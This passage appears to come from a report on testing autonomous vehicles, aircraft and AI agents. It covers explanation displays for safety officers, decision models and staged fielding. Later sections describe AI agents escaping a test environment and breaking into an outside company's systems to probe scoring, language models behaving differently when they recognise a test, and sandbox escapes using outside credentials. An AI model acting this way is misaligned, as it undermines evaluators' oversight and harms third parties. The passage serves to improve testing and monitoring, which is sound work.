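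This is encouraging for designers of test displays because it shows that people can use an agent's reasons without slowing down. But another Army experiment, *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found that more information can make people worse at catching errors. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in touch with their commanders. An agent suggested route changes and was right 66 per cent of the time. One group saw no reasons, a second saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons with additional detail.

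Participants performed better and were less likely to accept bad suggestions when they saw the agent's reasons. With the additional detail, they performed worse and deferred to the agent more. Like safety drivers, participants in the convoy task had other things to watch. A test team would be wise to start with a short reason and add more only if trials with its own staff show a benefit.

The type of explanation also matters. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 non-specialists to work out how a learned agent played a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw saliency maps, reward decomposition shown as bars, or both. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group without explanations. This fits the phantom launcher example, where engineers also needed two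 kinds of information. But two displays take longer to read than one, and the study measured understanding, not whether people could intervene in time.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always stay at least two squares from an opponent until you reach the flag".

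Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on faulty ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. A safety officer who approves a faulty set of rules may let a dangerous test go ahead. Test teams should therefore run proposed rules through a simulator before a flight instead of relying on someone to read them.

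Research on other kinds of decision has found similar over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

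None of these experiments required anyone to stop a real vehicle within seconds. Participants also saw errors much more often than they would with a mature system. Wright and colleagues' agent was wrong a third of the time, which gave participants reason to stay alert, whereas a safety driver may go months without a real emergency. The experiments may therefore overstate how carefully people would read explanations on a long shift. But test staff are looking for faults, which may make them more sceptical than people who have been told the system is there to help them.

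A test team can measure reaction times directly by replaying recorded hazards to its own safety officers, mixed with long stretches of normal operation. Some officers would get an alarm alone and others an alarm with a reason. The team would record how long each officer took to press stop, how many hazards they missed and how many safe runs they stopped. Comparing only how well the officers understood the system afterwards would not reveal any delay caused by the explanation.

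### Control-room practice

A safety officer who stops every surprising manoeuvre will end many good runs. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for US Air Force testers, points out that unexpected behaviour from an autonomous aircraft isn't necessarily wrong. The aircraft chooses its actions based on its own assessment of the situation, so staff may not know in advance what it will do.

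Livermore and Leonard's main answer is runtime assurance, which spares staff from judging each surprise within seconds. But they acknowledge that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurred and hard to draw in advance, and that more complicated scenarios require a more capable backup controller.

They also recommend mixing real aircraft with simulated ones, which gives staff more time because a simulated collision is harmless. For example, a real aircraft can fly towards a simulated one that its software treats as real. If the collision-avoidance software fails, nothing gets hit, so a safety officer can let the encounter continue and see what the software does. This tests the software's decisions, but the sensors that would detect a real aircraft need a separate test. The real aircraft can still hit the ground or leave the range, so staff need to watch for those hazards.

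Another option is to put test staff on board. The Air Force Test Pilot School has tested autonomy software in a crewed Learjet and in a modified F-16 called VISTA, now designated the X-62A. Both have a protection system that keeps them in controlled flight while the software is flying. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against another F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the pilots on board could switch the software off but never needed to. A pilot on board doesn't depend on a radio link and can feel the aircraft move, but can't tell from the motion alone why it moved.

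The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook has a chapter on the *test user interface*, the screens and controls that test staff use, and says designers of autonomous systems sometimes overlook these users. The interface should let testers create scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control software. It should also record data, give testers feedback in real time and include protections such as emergency stop buttons and interlocks.

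The chapter calls for real-time feedback on the system's performance, behaviour and responses. It mentions data from cognitive instrumentation only under data logging. It recommends clear graphs and charts but sets no limit on how long a safety officer should need to read them. It refers designers to general usability advice and a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. Neither would show whether someone can stop an aircraft in time, so a test team would have to add its own timed trials.

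The guidebook also warns that a comprehensive interface is expensive to develop and complicated to maintain, and that injected events may not capture everything that happens in the real world. A team with a limited budget should probably build the stop control and the alarm first. It can add displays of the system's reasoning later, once it knows which variables matter.

### Stopping a test, choosing the next run and finding the fault

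To stop a test, staff mainly need to know what the system is about to do and how long they have. The message "Will cross the fence in 12 seconds" is enough, because the safety officer should turn the aircraft back whether it has misread a coordinate or is ignoring the boundary. A reason is worth the time it takes to read only if it could change the decision. For example, if an aircraft turns sharply towards a road, the message "avoiding a drone on the left" might persuade the officer to let it finish the manoeuvre. But the drone may exist only in the aircraft's world model, so the officer should stop the run unless an independent source, such as a range radar, confirms the reason to continue.

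Staff can wait longer for an explanation when they *choose the next test point*, the set of conditions to try next. They may have minutes or hours between runs, enough to read a log or replay a decision. Suppose an aircraft passed too close to a launcher. If the log shows that it labelled the launcher a truck, the team should place the launcher against a different background in the next run. If the label was right, they should keep the background the same and change the amount of fuel or the length of the detour, to test the aircraft's priorities. An explanation can make a whole flight unnecessary, and if it is wrong, the next result may reveal the mistake.

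Livermore and Leonard want planning and analysis to be more closely linked than in a traditional flight-test programme, and they want feedback on the software's performance as early as possible. They expect teams to run most test points in simulation and fly only the most important ones. The controls in the Department of Defense's interface suit this work well, because a tester who suspects that a sensor reading caused an action can alter the reading and see whether the action changes.

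An explanation used for *diagnosing a fault afterwards* has no time limit, provided that the system recorded the necessary data. In Tempe, investigators used the recordings to obtain the labels, predicted paths and planned actions in the table above. By December 2018, Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. These changes address separate faults, and a video of the crash alone would not have revealed all of them.

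Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. The company reported that this version detected the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have braked in time to avoid her. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much each repair contributed. Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers knew well. The simulation is still better evidence than an explanation alone, because it shows the software responding differently to the same inputs.

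Software agents can be diagnosed in a similar way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into an outside company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in an inquiry published in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Staff had grounds to stop the agents without knowing this motive, because the agents had left the test environment. But the motive affects what OpenAI should repair. Stronger barriers might keep the agents in next time, but the agents would still tend to investigate the scoring instead of doing the task. Because METR inferred the motive afterwards, engineers would still need to test it, for example by changing what the agents can learn about the scoring and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

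## Do reasons seen in a test hold outside it?

Even a correct explanation that arrives in time covers only the decision it explains. Engineers may know that an aircraft turned left during a test because it had registered a launcher, but somebody still has to decide whether to let it fly over terrain it has never flown over before. No test programme can cover every situation, so testers have to infer what the system will do in most of them.

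Porter and colleagues argue that nobody can generalize from test results to untested conditions without a model of how the system decides. Engineers who test an ordinary aircraft fly it near the limits of its speed and altitude, and conclude that it is safe in between. They need few flights because they know from aerodynamics which factors affect the result, and the same aerodynamics applies to the next aircraft. Two autonomous systems may make decisions in entirely different ways, so testers have to work out the factors for each one. The strongest argument for knowing a system's reasons is that a tester who has only a record of good results doesn't know which conditions produced them, and so can't tell which changes in conditions would lead to bad ones.

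### Obtaining and checking a decision model

For Porter and colleagues, a *decision model* is an account of which information a system uses and how that information changes its behaviour. It can be a set of rules, an equation or a simplified program. They want testers to obtain, verify, validate and accredit the model.

How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design. If developers wrote the system as readable rules, testers can take the model from the design. If the system is a single large neural network, they have to vary the inputs and record how the outputs change, much as attribution methods do. If the system is a hybrid, they can read what passes between the modules and use data to check what each module does with it.

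Recorded pictures are enough for a classifier that only labels them, but a drone that can't identify an object may fly round it for a better view, which a recording can't supply. Testers therefore need a simulator that reproduces every factor that matters to the drone, but they need the model to find out which factors those are. Porter and colleagues propose alternating between simulation and live flights. Testers would use simulated runs to justify permission for limited live flights, then use those flights to check both the simulator and the model.

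Before spending much on those flights, experts should ask whether the model's strategy could work at all. A car that finds the edge of the road from painted lines will fail on a dirt road. If it has to use dirt roads, its developers should redesign it before anyone tests it further.

To *verify* the model, testers use it to predict what the system will do in particular conditions, then run the real software in those conditions and compare. To *validate* it, they repeat the comparison in more and more realistic settings, ending with live tests. They are trying to prove the model wrong, so a surprise counts against it even when the system performs well. The surprise shows that the testers have misunderstood something. Porter and colleagues prefer a predictable fault to such a surprise, since commanders can write operating rules to avoid the fault. Before counting a surprise against the model,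 testers have to rule out other causes, such as a sensor that broke during the run.

*Accrediting* the model means formally accepting it for a stated use. A tester who wants to estimate performance between two test points needs more detail than a soldier who must decide quickly whether to switch the system on. Porter and colleagues also want a graded judgement for each set of conditions instead of a single pass or fail. The procedure is a proposal, and they say several of the methods it needs are still being developed.

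### Two rules that agree on every test run

Porter and colleagues give an example of how testers can obtain the wrong model. In many places the ground rises at the edge of a road, because there is a kerb or a bank. A car trained there might learn that the road ends where the paving ends (rule A), or that it ends where the ground rises (rule B):

| Place | Paving ends | Ground rises | Rule A | Rule B |
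|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | Yes | Yes | Edge | Edge |
| Earth bank | Yes | Yes | Edge | Edge |
| Cliff | Yes | No | Edge | No edge |

If the test range has only kerbs and banks, both rules give the right answer on every run. At a cliff, a car that follows rule B drives over the edge. It is applying the same rule as before, although its behaviour seems to change suddenly.

More runs on the same range would not help. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the car follows A and not B:

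> odds after the runs = odds before × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

Both rules predict the same results, so the fraction is 1. A tester who starts with even odds still has even odds after 10,000 perfect runs.

An ordinary log would not show which rule the car was using either, because it would correctly record "road edge, two metres to the right" under both. The tester has to find out what produced the entry, for example by flattening the kerb in the recorded sensor data and running the perception software again. If the edge disappears from the world model, the car was relying on the rise. Alternatively, the tester can simulate a road beside a drop, where the two rules would give different results. Porter and colleagues recommend choosing test points that distinguish between competing models in this way.

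However, someone has to think of rule B first. An attribution map that highlights the kerb and ignores the paving might suggest it, so the map can be useful even if testers don't otherwise trust it. There may also be a rule C that nobody has thought of, and no procedure can guarantee that testers have listed every rule that fits their results.

### When the field differs from the range

Testers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct decision model when the field contains a different mix of situations from the test. As with the hazard probe, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when real hazards are rarer. In another of Porter and colleagues' examples, about 95 per cent of a mine detector's reports are correct on a range where half the routes are mined, but only 17 per cent are correct in a field where one route in 100 is mined. A soldier in that field should therefore interpret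 the reports quite differently, even though the system decides exactly as it did in the test.

How well a simulation predicts behavior in the field depends a lot on the task. After the satellite test described earlier, Hobbs and colleagues reran the flight on the ground from its actual starting conditions. They used a textbook simulation, a simulation connected to the flight processor, and one that also included the satellite's control board. All three closely matched the satellite's pointing and its avoidance of the Sun. The orientation error was mostly under five degrees and largest just after big turns.

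This is good evidence that the controller's behaviour carried over from the ground to orbit, but the case was favourable. A satellite's motion follows well-known physics, and the autonomy tests did not involve interpreting camera images. A car that has to recognise pedestrians in a new city faces many more conditions that its simulator may have left out.

The monitor can also miss unfamiliar conditions. An outlier score like BetterNet's is meant to warn staff of them, but it can respond only to differences that reach the network's activations. A car that follows rule B registers no rise at a cliff, so its activations there may look like those on an open road. The outlier score would then stay low while the car approached the drop, so testers should also check for unfamiliar conditions with something outside the network, such as a map of where the system has already driven.

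A monitor can also become less reliable on new tasks even when the system still performs well. Tatsat and Shater's risk probe did badly when they applied it to a second set of tasks. Staff who rely on a monitor in the field therefore need evidence that it works there, separate from the evidence about the system.

### When the system changes after the test

A decision model describes one version of a system. If developers retrain the car on new recordings and it moves from rule A to rule B, it will still pass every test on the old range. A *regression test*, which repeats old tests to check that an update has broken nothing, would miss the change unless it included a cliff or directly checked what the perception software uses.

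Continuous learning makes this much worse, because the system's decision process can change during every mission. Porter and colleagues advise the Pentagon not to pursue it for now. They point out that a system that changes continuously may get worse, and they doubt that it would learn fast enough to be useful. OpenAI's programs for a team video game needed about 10,000 years of simulated play, nearly 9,000 times the 10,000 hours a person typically needs to reach the same skill. An aircraft in service can't gather experience that way, because it learns from flights that happen in real time.

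They would instead have each system record new situations, so that developers can retrain the whole fleet at intervals and test each new version before release. If a programme still uses continuous learning, they suggest re-examining each system regularly, as is done with human operators. Units would run simple checks often, an expert would run more detailed ones less often, and the programme would periodically return every system to a formally tested version.

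Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to go through similar stages. Engineers now train the controller on the ground and don't let it learn in orbit. Later they may send up periodic updates, and eventually the spacecraft may train itself on board. That would leave little chance to test a new version before it acts, so safety would depend heavily on monitors and on guardrails that enforce fixed limits. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers have not yet established concrete steps for verifying such systems.

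The released version of a language model can differ from the tested version even on the day of release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was not identical to the model Anthropic released in November 2026. The difference may have been harmless, but anyone who wants to apply METR's findings to the released model needs to know what changed.

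### When a model recognises the test

Some AI models can tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early cases. Claude 3 Opus remarked, without prompting, that a task looked like a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and could often identify a test's purpose.

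This creates another pair of rules that testers can't tell apart using ordinary runs. An agent might follow the rule "use only permitted tools", or the rule "use only permitted tools if this looks like a test". Both rules produce the same behaviour in every test the agent recognises.

Many models hold the information that the second rule would need. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of six models with publicly available weights. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a test prompt higher than an ordinary one in more than 70 per cent of pairs. The probes may have partly detected differences in wording, and a model does not necessarily use all the information it represents.

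Models also appear to behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when they reduced it. A low rate of covert actions in a test may therefore understate the rate in real use. Counting remarks about testing also misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

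White-box methods allow a more direct experiment. Researchers collect activations from texts that look like tests and texts that look like real use. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents "this is a test". They then subtract some multiple of it, α, from the model's activations, h, while the model works on a test:

> h′ = h − αv

If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour in the test probably depended partly on recognising the test. This lets testers vary whether the model recognises a test, which is hard to do on a range because everything there is a test.

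Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found some increase in misaligned behaviour. It has since repeated the work with newer models in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany each release. Mowshowitz quotes the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in his article *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing test awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model), and had limited effects on Anthropic's other evaluations.

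The card offers two interpretations. One is that Claude Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. The other is that thinking "this might be a test" may be part of how it recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would think the same and refuse when a real criminal made the request. Mowshowitz says it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. Researchers could, for example, check whether the test representation is also active when the model receives real attempts at misuse.

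The experiment may also have left the model with some awareness that it was being tested, so the measured increases could be too small. Anthropic found that the intervention made the model write about tests less often but had much less effect on awareness it didn't write down. The increases could also be too large if the subtraction damaged the model's judgement in other ways, so researchers need the same kind of control as in the tree-feature example.

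The results for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, were similar. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's card, suppression increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Suppressing the model's sensitivity to monitoring produced the highest misalignment score of six conditions, about 2.6. The altered model still showed misaligned behaviour less often than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were more concerning because suppression increased its deception by more than in earlier models.

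Anthropic released the newest of these models, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. For its card, an AI investigator with access to readings of the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and another AI model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. The card's figures appear in a post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

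| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the new model's awareness of being tested makes it harder to predict how it will behave in real use. But cheema says that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious omission. A model that suspects a test might double-check its arithmetic or hide a forbidden action. Either would raise the percentage, but testers would have to treat them very differently.

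Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Greater awareness of being tested seems unlikely to explain the improvement alone, because Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in only 3.3 per cent of tasks, although its audit score for test awareness was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured awareness on different tasks. Suppressing awareness during the sandbox tasks would be a better test.

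Evidence on how often models believe they are in a test during real use is limited. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), a blog post, reports that Claude appeared to suspect a test on 26 per cent of the programming problems in one well-known benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real sessions. These figures rely on Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text, which is known to invent details. Real sessions also include many tasks that don't resemble a benchmark. If the contrast holds up, though, a decision model derived only from benchmarks describes a state, suspicion of a test, that is rare in real use.

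### From language models to vehicles and robots

All this evidence comes from models trained on huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, so it is weak evidence about a network that only steers a satellite. Hobbs and colleagues describe such controllers as fairly simple, usually with two to six layers of 32 to 512 units each, and a trained one typically gives the same output for the same input. A network that receives only angles and rates of turn has no obvious way to represent the idea of a test.

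Vehicles can still act differently on a test range than elsewhere because the objects there are different. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter that ignores a small rocket whose smoke imitates a missile launch. The aircraft may have missed the simulated threat or correctly identified it as harmless. In a hybrid system, testers can change the label that the perception module passes on, so that the rest of the software treats the imitation as a missile. This bypasses the perception software, which they then have to test separately. Testers can't relabel objects reliably in a single large network.

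The findings are more relevant to a robot that takes instructions from a language model, such as the one Google DeepMind asked to pack a suitcase, and directly relevant to software agents. Language models may also control more machines in future, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics evaluations. But Anthropic's suppression experiments used conversations and computer tasks, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a robot.

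A vehicle team can run a simpler check on its own system by repeating a manoeuvre in simulation, with ordinary objects in place of the cones, range markings and dummy targets, to see whether the vehicle acts differently. Porter and colleagues also recommend keeping the exact scoring criteria secret from developers, varying the test sites and not letting developers collect training data there. These measures make it harder for developers to produce, deliberately or not, a system that performs well only on the range.

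### The case for staged fielding

Critics of this approach could argue that testers should spend less effort inferring behaviour and more observing it. They would give the system a small, low-risk job in the real world, watch it closely and extend its duties as it succeeds. Real use includes conditions that a test range leaves out, and testers would not have to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

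Porter and colleagues support a version of this alongside their decision models. They compare it to training hospital doctors, using a robot neurosurgeon as an example. Brains differ too much for a simulator to replace real operations, and a mistake could kill the patient. A junior doctor starts with low-risk tasks under supervision, and senior doctors ask what the junior would do in harder cases. The robot would start with its least dangerous task. Like the reconnaissance fighter described earlier, it would record what it would have done in the other tasks, and it would take on more of them as those decisions proved sound. Its software can stay frozen throughout, so each stage provides evidence about the same system.

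Staged tests can find faults without an explanation of the software's reasons. Before the satellite's flight, its engineers ran thousands of textbook simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight with both the processor and the control board. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the software was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

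In *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026) describe testing a missile safety device on a crewed NASA aircraft. The device issues a command to destroy a missile if the missile crosses a boundary. The test flight, in September 2025, used boundaries like those of a real missile flight. The device issued the command after each boundary crossing and after a simulated loss of GPS, and it switched itself off after passing a set point, as its rules required. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

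The device received the same data as it would on a missile, but the aircraft did not reproduce a missile's speed, vibration or mounting. Because engineers know the rules the device follows, they can tell that its logic doesn't need retesting at missile speed, but its GPS reception and timing do. If the device used an opaque network instead, they would have much less basis for deciding which results would also hold on a missile.

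Monitoring can continue after the system enters service. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook includes continuous testing and testing after acceptance among its methods. Monitoring in service also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, since real work gives a model fewer signs of a test, but a model may still detect that supervisors are watching or that its actions have no effect.

Rare failures are a greater problem, as they are for explosive weapons. To be 95 per cent confident that a vehicle fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, its operators would need about 30,000 trips without a serious failure, or 300 days at 100 trips a day. Peacetime service may also never include the conditions that matter most to a military buyer, such as an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

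If engineers update the system during those 300 days, they must decide whether to start counting again. If they changed only the route planner, and the new version's perception software produces the same world model as before from all the recorded sensor data, they can reasonably keep the earlier evidence about perception and repeat only the trips that test planning. If the system is a single network that they have retrained from end to end, they have no such grounds for keeping any of the earlier evidence.
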